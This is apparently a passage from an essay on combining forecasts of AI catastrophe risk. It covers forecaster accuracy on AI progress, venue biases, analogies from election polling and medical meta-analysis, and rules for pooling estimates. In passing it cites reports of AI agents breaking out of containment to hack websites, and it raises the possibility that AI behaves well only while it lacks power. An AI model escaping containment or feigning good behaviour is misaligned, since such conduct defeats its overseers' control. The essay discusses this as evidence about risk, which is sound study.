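| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little, and superforecasters were further off on each of these questions. But across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

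Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and there the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

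The experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which helped their accuracy in AI and hurt it in climate technology. People who work on a technology may expect it to progress faster than others do. If so, the AI experts did better partly because their field happened to move fast, and their record is weaker evidence that they understand AI's dangers. The climate results also mean that superforecasters don't underrate technology in general, so an upward correction should apply only to their AI forecasts.

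The institute also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either one, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend algorithm. An algorithm that always predicts no change would put the risk of AI catastrophe at zero, so questions on which it scores well are a poor way to find people who can judge rare disasters.

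Accuracy on these questions did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk, so someone combining estimates can't use it to decide whose risk estimates deserve more weight. But the accuracy score also covers bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy, so it could hide a link between errors about AI progress and errors about AI risk. Someone who did well on hydrogen prices and badly on language models could get a middling overall score.

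### Forecasts made since late 2024

In October 2026, Todd scored forecasts about the previous 18 months of AI progress, including some he had made as a member of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The table also includes a forecast from the panel's eighth survey.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
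| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, in hours of expert work | 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

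FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd's August 2025 forecast was more optimistic than most of the panel's, yet AI had reached 40% by the end of that year. It scored 94% in September 2026, close to the 97% he had expected in 2030.

Respondents to one survey, who tended to be worried about AI risk, did forecast FrontierMath accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were less accurate elsewhere, underestimating AI by 13 percentage points on simple computer tasks and by 20 on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

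Revenue is a useful check on the benchmark results, because a company can't raise it by training a model for a particular test. Even very bullish revenue forecasts were too low. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year by then. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies combined by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

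The largest miss concerned mathematics. In the fourth round of AI Impacts' survey, in December 2024, researchers' median estimate was that AI would not solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054, according to Todd. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, on 8 September 2026. According to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models on 20 November.

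At a constant hazard, the researchers' median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. Todd, who had been ahead of most forecasters on other questions, estimated 7% by the end of 2027 and so was nearly as surprised. The result matters for the pool because AI Impacts draws these researchers from much the same population as those who put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 5%.

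Small tests can exaggerate how wrong a forecast was. In late 2025, LEAP's experts predicted that the best AI system would score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that there were only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, compared with the roughly two that the experts' 14% implied. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2 solved two more than all of them combined.

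### Which venues came closest

Todd ranked the public and the superforecasters together, both behind the AI experts. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

That looks too favorable compared with the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website where only one of five settled predictions had come true by September. The failures include Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site selects the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, just like one that never comes true. A leader whose predicted dates were always a year too early would score zero, despite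 being far closer than researchers whose dates were 28 years too late.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, by speed in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and revised this to about 75% in July. At 65%, a development that the scenario puts 12 months away takes about 18. The scenario overestimated the speed of progress, which is the opposite of the superforecasters' error, and it was off by less than most.

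The ranking of venues was less clear in earlier contests. Between 2021 and 2023, machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had several groups forecast AI test scores. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus users and Steinhardt himself were best calibrated, while superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), however, says experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. It adds that AI researchers surveyed in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, expected it to be years before AI could write a high school history essay.

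Surveys of researchers have not always been too cautious. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and judged the experts about right overall. Scoring only the 2016 round or only the 2024 round could lead to opposite conclusions about the same venue.

Metaculus has a mixed record too. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, found that participants in a Metaculus prize tournament on AI progress underestimated benchmark scores. They overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. AI forecasting systems have a long record on ForecastBench, but few of its questions resemble those in the tournament.

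A venue's bias can also change faster than its reputation. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster on LEAP expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the median member of the public. Superforecasters are no longer the cautious group on every question about AI progress, so a correction based on their 2022 errors may not suit their current forecasts.

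### How much the scores can show

The tournament's four AI results look like strong evidence for preferring the experts. We can measure its strength by dividing the probability the experts gave each result by the probability the superforecasters gave it, which yields ratios of about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the questions were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

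But the questions were not independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, which raised all four results. If the four results count as a single surprise, the combined ratio is only about 2.8 to 1, the typical ratio for one question. The correct ratio is between the two figures, and probably nearer the lower one.

Todd's account of his own mistakes shows how forecast errors become dependent. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so he often forecast a result halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, so most of his forecasts were too low. Adding ten more benchmarks would have tested the same guess again.

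The choice of questions also affects how accurate forecasters look. Organisers ask about things that seem uncertain, so they rarely ask about a test that AI has already mastered. A new benchmark therefore starts with low scores, which AI companies then compete to raise. Forecasters who expect slow change will do badly on such questions even if they are good at judging how the world reacts to AI. Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected little effect on output and employment by now.

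Even within mathematics, AI's results on the benchmark differ from its results in open research. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that AI can fully solve a typical research problem about 90% of the time if it is well defined. Yet by autumn 2026, AI alone had solved only five of the 49 open problems on Epoch AI's list, and people working with AI had solved another five. A forecaster could have greatly underestimated AI's performance on FrontierMath and still been roughly right about that list.

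Causing the deaths of 800 million people is much less like a well-defined problem. It would depend on what AI systems try to do, who gives them access to what, and whether anyone stops them. None of the resolved questions tested whether forecasters can judge those things. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. These would supply more outcomes, but again mostly about capabilities.

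A few questions cover a longer period and resolve in 2030. For example, participants in the 2022 tournament forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute hopes these questions will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk.

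### From errors about progress to errors about risk

If a venue's forecasters put the risk of catastrophe low partly because they expected AI to improve slowly, their estimate should go up once AI has improved quickly. Aaronson (2026) makes a blunt version of this argument in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. He writes that twenty years ago, even sceptical computer scientists agreed it would be time to panic when certain things happened, such as AI agents breaking out of containment to hack websites, and AI solving a Millennium Problem. Both have now happened, and he objects to people who respond by choosing a new warning sign.

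The argument holds only if risk rises with the speed of progress. LEAP's experts accept this, since their median risk for 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. The venue's forecasters must also have judged correctly how dangerous a given level of AI would be. If they underestimated progress, they may also have overestimated the danger of each step, and the two errors would partly cancel. Finally, the estimate must predate the unexpectedly fast progress. Someone who gave 2% in 2022 and still gives 2% after the events of 2026 may have reconsidered both how fast AI is progressing and how dangerous a given level of it would be.

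The opposing argument is that AI now has abilities that many people thought would be dangerous, and no catastrophe has happened. How much this should reassure someone depends on what they expected. Suppose they gave a 10% chance to the view that AI this capable has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a 90% chance to the view that the danger is negligible. A year without a catastrophe would lower the 10% to 8.2%. But AI solved a Millennium Problem only three months ago, and three months without a catastrophe lower it only to 9.5%.

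The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is not evidence against people who expect danger only from AI far more capable than today's, because they predicted it too. It is strong evidence only against the view that AI like today's would almost certainly cause a catastrophe immediately, and hardly any published forecast implies that.

AI's behaviour provides more evidence than the absence of a disaster, but people interpret it differently. In November 2026, Patel hosted Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. One of their main disagreements was how relevant it is that current AI systems mostly seem nice, given that future ones will be far more numerous and capable. If good behaviour today predicts good behaviour later, it is a reason to lower risk estimates. It is much weaker evidence if a system behaves well only because it lacks the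 power to do otherwise.

The break-outs that worry Aaronson need the same care. Their strength as evidence depends on how much more likely they were if AI is dangerous than if it isn't. They are weak evidence if careless testing would have led to them either way. If they were twice as likely in the dangerous case, they would raise a 10% belief that AI is dangerous to 18%, which easily outweighs the evidence from three quiet months.

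A forecaster can accept both arguments. If in 2022 she saw a 30% chance of very powerful AI by 2050, and a 10% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, her estimate was 3%, ignoring other routes to catastrophe. Doubling the chance of powerful AI raises that to 6%. If calm and good behaviour also persuade her to halve the chance that such AI causes a catastrophe, her estimate returns to 3%. For most venues, the resolved questions strongly support a large increase in the chance of powerful AI, but they provide almost no evidence about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

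The resolved questions confirm that superforecasters expected too little AI progress in 2022, which was the condition for adding 0.3 to 0.9 to the log-odds of their 2.13% estimate for 2100. The upper end of that range also assumes that they were about right about the danger of powerful AI. Estimates collected in 2026 should not automatically get the same increase, because the forecasters had already seen some of the unexpected progress. For example, LEAP's experts gave their 2% estimate for 2050 after AI had exceeded their coding forecasts but before it solved a Millennium Problem.

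## Estimating and removing the bias of each venue

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel puts the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, and its four AI models gave 6% at launch. Resolved questions provide some evidence of whether each figure might be too high or too low, but not enough to determine by how much. Part of any correction therefore has to come from an assumption, and a simple model shows which part.

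### What comparisons between venues can reveal

For a whole venue, the earlier model of one person's answer becomes

reported log-odds = true log-odds for the question + venue bias + noise

The true log-odds are what an unbiased forecaster would give with the venues' combined information. Noise is small in a large group, so we can ignore it for now. The panel's 2% is −3.89 in log-odds and the models' 6% is −2.75. Each figure is the true value plus that venue's bias. This gives two equations with three unknowns (the true value and two biases), so any true value fits if the biases are chosen to match.

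| If the true value is | Panel's bias | AI models' bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +1.40 | +2.54 |
| 2% | 0 | +1.14 |
| 3.5% | −0.57 | +0.57 |
| 6% | −1.14 | 0 |
| 20% | −2.51 | −1.37 |

Every row fits the two estimates perfectly. The rows differ only by a constant that is added to the true value and subtracted from both biases, which leaves the reported figures unchanged. The estimates therefore fix only the difference between the biases, at 1.14. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because even unlimited data of the same kind would not show which row is right.

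Adding a third venue doesn't help, because it brings one more estimate and one more unknown bias. Adding questions doesn't help either, even when there are more estimates than unknowns. If two venues answer ten questions, and each venue's bias is the same on every question, there are 20 estimates and 12 unknowns (ten true values and two biases). But adding a constant to all ten true values and subtracting it from both biases leaves all 20 estimates unchanged.

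Extra questions can at least show whether a venue's bias is constant. The AI models' log-odds are higher than the panel's by 0.45 for 2030, 1.14 for 2050 and 0.98 for 2100. Someone who trusts the panel might subtract 1.14 from the models' log-odds at every deadline. That correction works reasonably well for 2100, where it brings the models' figure to 4.3%, close to the panel's 5%, but poorly for 2030, where it brings their figure to 0.15%, half of the panel's 0.3%.

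### How elections fix the level for pollsters

Election pollsters have the same problem until the votes are counted. Each firm's methods and question wording push its figures slightly towards one party, a bias that *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022) calls a house effect. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) describes an election model that includes several other biases. Telephone and internet polls differ on average, as do polls of registered and likely voters. Supporters of one party may also become less willing to answer, and this bias changes during a campaign.

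Comparing polls before an election can show that one firm's figures are two points better for the Democrats than another's, but only the result can show which firm was closer to the truth. *Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition* (2016) measures each poll's error against the result and splits it into parts, including a bias that the pollster carries from one election to the next and a bias that all pollsters share in one election. After a few elections, a forecaster can subtract a firm's usual house effect from its next poll.

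The shared bias is harder to remove because it differs from one election to the next. Polls had well-known misses in the British election of 2015, the Brexit referendum of 2016, and several US states in 2016 and 2020. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (Han, Gelman and Vehtari, 2025) examines a forecasting model that works in log-odds and assumes that the shared error is zero on average, which can't be tested with polls alone.

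One test used the data available two weeks before the 2016 US election and added a small expected shared bias to the model, worth about one percentage point in a close race. Many electoral votes changed sides in the forecast. A headline such as "80% chance of a Democratic victory" can therefore depend heavily on an assumption about shared bias that past elections have often contradicted. The forecast also moved less in states where the economy and past results already favoured the Democrats. A shared error that the model doesn't account for distorts its other estimates, in a pattern that reflects the model's structure more than the polls.

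Forecasters can learn from past elections how large the shared error in polls tends to be, but there have been no AI catastrophes from which to estimate the venues' shared error.

### Four anchors

An anchor supplies the missing equation. The simplest one is to assume that the biases add up to zero. With estimates of 2% and 6%, the true value is then the average of their log-odds, which is 3.5% when converted back to a probability. Averaging the log-odds without correcting for bias gives the same result, because subtracting biases that add up to zero doesn't change the average.

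The assumption also makes each venue's bias depend on which other venues are on the list. Adding the laboratory staff's uncorrected 19% raises the average to 6.3%. The panel's implied bias then goes from −0.57 to −1.19, and the AI models' implied bias goes from positive to slightly negative, even though there is no new evidence about either.

Another anchor is to assume that one venue is right. The answer is then 2% or 6%, depending on the venue chosen, and the other venue has no effect on it. People can make this assumption without noticing, for example by calling laboratory staff "biased upwards" because they give higher figures than superforecasters. That treats superforecasters as unbiased. The assumption is reasonable if there is outside evidence for trusting one venue much more than the rest, but then there is little reason to pool the estimates.

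A third possibility is to assume that errors on resolved questions carry over to catastrophe. This is the closest thing to an election result, and it sets the level for each venue separately. If Todd's ranking of forecasts about AI progress carried over, superforecasters' estimates would need a bigger increase than experts', and company leaders' estimates would need a small decrease. But it takes many questions to measure a bias in log-odds. For n independent yes-or-no questions with probabilities near p, the standard error of a venue's average bias is about

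1/√(n × p × (1 − p))

Reducing the standard error of a venue's estimated bias to 0.5 takes 16 resolved questions with probabilities near 50%, or 84 with probabilities near 5%. The 2022 tournament had 38 resolved questions by mid-2025, which would give a standard error of 0.74 if they were independent and all near 5%.

No one knows how much of a measured bias carries over to forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose a venue's forecasts of AI progress were 0.8 too low in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.4, and that any fraction of this bias, from none to all, is equally likely to carry over. The best correction is then +0.4, which raises an estimate of 2% to 3%. The correction has a standard deviation of 0.33, so zero is still quite plausible.

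The last anchor is a stated prior on bias, which is a written judgement of the likely size and direction of each venue's bias, and of how uncertain these are. If someone thinks the panel and the AI models each have a separate bias centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1, the result is again 3.5%, but now with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 13%. That range should contain the true value 95% of the time.

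A stated prior on each venue's bias is the most defensible anchor for estimates of AI catastrophe risk. Trusting one venue completely amounts to a prior that its bias is certainly zero, which few people would accept if they saw it written down. Resolved questions can inform the prior without determining it. Medical researchers have also faced the objection that such priors are subjective, and they have a practical way of dealing with it.

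### Bias adjustment in medicine

Medical researchers often have to combine studies that differ in quality. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) reanalysed eight studies of an injection for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood, who can develop antibodies that endanger a later baby. Only one study was a randomised trial. Several compared treated women with women who had given birth years earlier, when their care may have differed in other ways.

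The researchers first described an ideal version of each study, without design flaws. They distinguished internal bias, the difference between the actual study and the ideal one, from external bias, the difference between the ideal study and the question they wanted to answer. For AI risk, restating the estimates as answers to one question corrects much of the external bias, so what remains is mostly internal bias.

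Four assessors then read the studies, agreed on a checklist of possible flaws, and separately judged how much each flaw might have changed the result. Each assessor marked a range that she thought was twice as likely to contain the true bias as to miss it. In a normal distribution, that 67% range extends about one standard deviation either side of the centre. The centre of the range shifts the study's estimate, and the width adds to its uncertainty.

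Before adjustment, the eight studies together gave an odds ratio of 0.28 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.46), which means that the injection cut the odds of developing antibodies by 72%. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56). The estimated benefit was slightly larger, but the variance had almost tripled. The largest study lost the most precision, because it had little random error to begin with and its possible biases were no smaller than other studies'. The same would happen to a survey of several thousand AI researchers.

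Turner and colleagues answer the charge of subjectivity by arguing that reviewers make even stronger judgements when they exclude some studies and treat the rest as perfect. Adjustment makes those judgements explicit, so critics can change them and recalculate. Using each assessor's opinions alone gave odds ratios between 0.25 and 0.31, a narrower range than one might expect. But all four assessors had co-written the paper, and a more varied group might have disagreed more.

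Simpler methods give less rigorous studies less weight without shifting their estimates. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes one that gives randomised trials a weight of 1, studies based on patient registries 0.5 and series of individual cases 0.2. Such weighting works if the biases average zero or have already been removed. Giving a venue less weight because its members are probably too worried treats a bias with a known direction as if it were noise.

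Medicine also has a check on estimates of bias that AI risk lacks. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis* cites a study of 228 collections of trials, in which problems with randomisation and blinding exaggerated the effects of treatments by about 10% on average. An assessor of medical trials can start from that figure, but there is no comparable collection of catastrophe forecasts with known outcomes from which to calculate one for AI risk.

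### The method applied to the expert panel

Ideally, the expert panel would ask the same question of everyone it was meant to represent, in a format that doesn't affect the answers, and everyone would know about AI progress up to the day of the analysis. An assessor lists the ways the real panel differs from this ideal and gives a 67% range, in log-odds, for the bias each difference causes. Negative numbers mean the panel's figure is too low. The ranges below are one possible set of judgements.

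| Possible source of bias | 67% range | Centre | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members expected too little AI progress | −1.0 to −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Worried experts were likelier to join | −0.1 to +0.5 | +0.2 | 0.3 |
| Percentages inflate small risks | −0.1 to +0.5 | +0.2 | 0.3 |
| Anything not on the list | −0.6 to +0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total | | −0.2 | 0.84 |

The centres add. If the sources are independent, their variances add too, so the total standard deviation is √(0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.6²), or 0.84. Subtracting a bias of −0.2 raises the panel's log-odds from −3.89 to −3.69, or a probability of 2.4%.

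The interval changes far more than the estimate. With a few hundred members, random variation in who was on the panel might have a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives a 95% interval of 1.7% to 2.4%. Including the possible biases widens it to between 0.5% and 11.5%. If the four sources were positively correlated, the interval would be wider still, and with perfect correlation it would run from 0.1% to 37%.

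Several people should fill in the table separately. Turner and colleagues recommend four or five assessors and combine their answers by taking the median of the centres and the median of the standard deviations. The result represents a typical assessor, so recruiting more assessors doesn't make the estimate look more certain. Judging took about an hour per study, plus at least an hour of preparation and three hours for whoever filled in the checklist, which is little time compared with running another survey.

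Some biases multiply the log-odds instead of adding a constant to them. Market prices for distant events, for example, tend to be too close to 50%, which amounts to multiplying the log-odds by a factor below one. With a factor of 0.8, a belief of 2% becomes a price of 4.3 cents and a belief of 10% becomes 14.7 cents, so the log-odds shift by 0.78 and 0.44 respectively. Dividing the log-odds of the price by the factor removes the bias. Turner and colleagues likewise use separate scales for biases that add to a treatment's effect and biases that multiply it.

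### The limit on precision

Collecting more estimates can't remove a bias that all the venues share. To see how much this matters, split each venue's bias into a part common to all venues, with standard deviation s, and a separate part with standard deviation d. The average of n venues then has a variance of

s² + d²/n

Adding venues reduces only the second term. The table assumes that s and d are both 1, that ordinary noise is negligible, and that the venues' estimates average 5% after any shifts.

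| Number of venues | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% to 46% |
| 2 | 0.5% to 37% |
| 4 | 0.6% to 32% |
| 16 | 0.7% to 28% |
| Infinitely many | 0.7% to 27% |

Increasing the number of venues from four to infinity barely changes the interval. Halving the standard deviation of the shared bias while keeping four venues would narrow the interval to between 1.3% and 17%. An experiment on whether percentages inflate experts' estimates of small risks could therefore be more useful than any number of new surveys.

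Statisticians have known about this limit for decades. Clemen and Winkler found that the upper bounds on the precision of dependent sources tend to be "remarkably low" (*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, 1985). In medicine, Welton, Ades and colleagues derived limits on how much one can learn from studies at high risk of bias (*Models for potentially biased evidence in meta-analysis using empirically based priors*, 2009). Turner and colleagues treated the biases of different studies as independent, but expected that in reality they were positively correlated and that the studies should therefore count for even less.

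The venues for AI risk probably share biases. Most of them collect percentages, their members read many of the same arguments, and the AI models were trained on what everyone else wrote. Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive provide some evidence of this. Sarma and colleagues report that the dates from expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved earlier. In the survey they cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in one year. They take the agreement between methods as a sign that the shift is real. If they are right, the previous dates were too late in all of these venues, and averaging them would not have removed the error.

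The standard deviation of 1 for the shared bias is a judgement that can't be checked by comparing venues, because a shared bias moves all their estimates together and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Large differences between venues must come from their separate biases or real disagreements, and the shared bias may be large even when the venues agree closely.

### Correcting only the forecast of AI progress

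Conditional forecasts allow a partial correction that needs a weaker anchor. Someone who trusts the panel to judge how dangerous a given world would be, but not how fast AI will progress, can keep the panel's conditional estimates and replace its probabilities for different rates of progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute gives the panel's median risk of catastrophe by 2050 as 1% if progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. If w is the probability of rapid progress and there are only these two scenarios, the total risk is

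(1 − w) × 1% + w × 5%

A weight of 25% on rapid progress gives a 2% risk, the same as the panel's unconditional median. Raising the weight to 70% gives 3.8%, an increase of 0.66 in log-odds. Even certainty of rapid progress gives only 5%, so changing this weight alone cannot raise the panel's estimate to Amodei's 25%.

Views about that speed differ enough for the weights to matter. In spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected this around 2050 if it happened at all. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all think that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows it down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of this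 happening before 2029 at 50%. Someone pooling estimates who finds them convincing could easily put 70% on the rapid scenario, while someone who doesn't might leave it at 25%.

The weights also go out of date, as the panel's rising forecasts of AI's impact show. Anyone who changes the weights should record the date and the reasons.

There are two problems with the arithmetic. First, the formula holds for each person but not necessarily for medians. Imagine a panel of three:

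| Expert | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Chance of rapid progress | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 5% | 50% | 2.55% |
| B | 1% | 2% | 10% | 1.1% |
| C | 2% | 20% | 20% | 5.6% |
| Median | 1% | 5% | 20% | 2.55% |

Putting the medians into the formula gives 1.8%, but the median total is 2.55%. With the individual answers, one could change the weights for each person and then take the median. The 25% in the calculation for the real panel is likewise the number that makes the medians fit, and it may not be any expert's answer.

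The other problem is that the institute's summary gives no risk figure for the survey's moderate scenario. Suppose someone puts 70% on rapid progress, 20% on moderate and 10% on slow. If the moderate scenario is as safe as the slow one, the total is still 3.8%. If it is as dangerous as the rapid one, the total is 4.6%. The omission matters more with less weight on rapid progress. With 25% on rapid, 50% on moderate and 25% on slow, the total could be from 2% to 4%.

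### Signs of a bad correction

A correction is suspect if every adjustment moves the estimate in the direction its author hoped for. An analyst can easily think of five reasons why experts might understate the risk and, by adding a modest 0.3 in log-odds for each, raise an estimate of 2% to 8.4%. Someone with the opposite view can lower the same estimate to 0.45% by thinking of five reasons why experts might exaggerate. To guard against this, analysts should look for biases in both directions before adding anything up, and have people with different views fill in the table.

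Assessors should also judge a venue's bias by its methods, not by its estimate. Turner and colleagues insist that the size of a study's result must not influence opinions about its bias, and would ideally hide the results from assessors. This is hard with AI risk, because most people qualified to assess the venues already know who gives which estimates. They can at least write down their ranges for a new survey's bias before its results are published.

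Counting one bias twice is an easier mistake to make, because the same bias can appear under different names. Raising the weight on rapid progress from 25% to 70% adds 0.66 to the panel's log-odds, but the table of biases already includes a correction of 0.6 because members expected too little progress. Someone who applies both corrects the same error twice and gets 6.7% instead of 3.8%. Selection bias can also be counted twice, if someone lowers a survey's estimate because worried people were more likely to answer, and then lowers it again because its respondents seem more worried than other experts.

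The most tempting mistake is to remove real disagreement, because in the model, knowledge that only one venue's forecasters have looks exactly like bias. In the medical example, the adjusted studies no longer differed by more than their errors could explain. Turner and colleagues regard that as a good sign, and would suspect a problem if large differences remained. Their studies were all designed to measure the effect of one treatment, but forecasters may have different evidence and different theories of how AI will behave. A correction that makes them all agree has probably removed some of what they know.

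The 22 forecasters who spent eight weeks discussing AI risk are an extreme case, with group medians of 20% and 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. Treating the whole gap as bias and splitting it evenly in log odds moves both groups to 1.7%, which is more than ten times the lower median and less than a tenth of the higher one. The pooled estimate would then look precise because the corrected figures are identical. It is better to subtract only bias that has an identifiable cause and a defensible size, and to let the rest of the gap widen the interval.

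## Choosing a rule for combining the adjusted estimates

Corrected estimates still differ, and the rule for combining them can matter as much as the corrections. For example, the expert panel's figure for 2100 is 5%, the AI models' is 12.3% and the AI safety leaders' is 25%. This example treats all three as already restated and corrected, although the safety leaders answered a question about extinction or disempowerment. The pooled probability ranges from 0.7% to 14.1%, depending on the rule.

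### Five rules and one example

Call the estimates p₁ to pₙ.

- The arithmetic mean, which statisticians call linear pooling, is (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n.
- The median is the middle estimate, or halfway between the middle two.
- A trimmed mean drops the k highest and k lowest estimates and averages the rest.
- The geometric mean of odds converts the estimates to odds, o₁ to oₙ, takes (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n) and converts the result back to a probability. Averaging the log-odds gives the same answer. For a yes-or-no event, so does logarithmic pooling.
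- An extremised mean multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor a above one, which turns a pooled probability p into p^a/(p^a + (1 − p)^a).

The three estimates have log-odds of −2.94, −1.96 and −1.10, which average −2.00, a probability of 11.9%. Multiplying that average by 1.5 gives −3.00, or 4.7%, and multiplying it by 2.5 gives −5.01, or 0.7%.

The superforecasters' estimate is a natural fourth input. The table uses their 2022 median of 2.13% because the summary of the 2026 survey gives no median for them. Correcting for their expecting too little AI progress adds 0.6 to the log-odds, using the middle of the correction's range, and raises the estimate to 3.8%.

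| Rule | Three estimates | With superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 14.1% | 11.5% |
| Median | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 11.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, extremised by 1.5 | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| The same, extremised by 2.5 | 0.7% | 0.3% |

With so few inputs, the trimmed mean equals the median. The rules that don't extremise give fairly similar results, but both extremised figures are below every estimate that went into them.

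The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimates, while the geometric mean of odds is much more sensitive to the lowest. If the panel had said 0.5% instead of 5%, the arithmetic mean of the three estimates would fall only from 14.1% to 12.6%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall by about half, from 11.9% to 5.8%. Someone who wants a high or low answer can therefore move the result in that direction by choosing the rule.

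### What each rule assumes

The arithmetic mean is the right rule for someone who thinks that one of the three venues has the correct probability, and that each is equally likely to be the one. Her own probability is a third of 5%, plus a third of 12.3%, plus a third of 25%. This describes some disagreements about AI reasonably well, because one side's whole picture of the future may be wrong.

In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) accept linear pooling as a fair way to represent a group's opinions, but not as a way to make the best use of the group's evidence. For that, they recommend geometric pooling if everyone has the same information, and multiplying the probabilities together if everyone's information is private.

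The geometric mean of odds suits estimates from people who have seen the same evidence and whose errors in judging its strength are symmetrical in log-odds. These assumptions match the model used here to correct venue bias, but the geometric mean is still an approximation. Baccelli and Stewart's *Support for Geometric Pooling* identifies conditions under which it agrees with a full Bayesian analysis of everyone's opinions, but describes those conditions as restrictive.

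The median is sensible as long as most of the estimates are. But it doesn't reflect how far the other estimates are from it, so the three-venue result would be the same even if the safety leaders had said 90%.

The choice of scoring rule can also guide the choice of pooling rule. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, showed that the arithmetic mean corresponds to the Brier score and the logarithmic pool (here, the geometric mean of odds) to the logarithmic score. In each case, the pooled forecast beats the average score of its inputs by the same amount whatever the outcome. The arithmetic mean, 14.1%, has a Brier penalty 0.0068 lower than the three venues' average, whether or not there is a catastrophe. The geometric mean of odds, 11.9%, has a logarithmic penalty 0.030 lower than the venues' average, again in both cases. Anyone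 who thinks the difference between 0.1% and 1% is important has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score, and therefore the geometric mean of odds.

### New evidence that everyone shares

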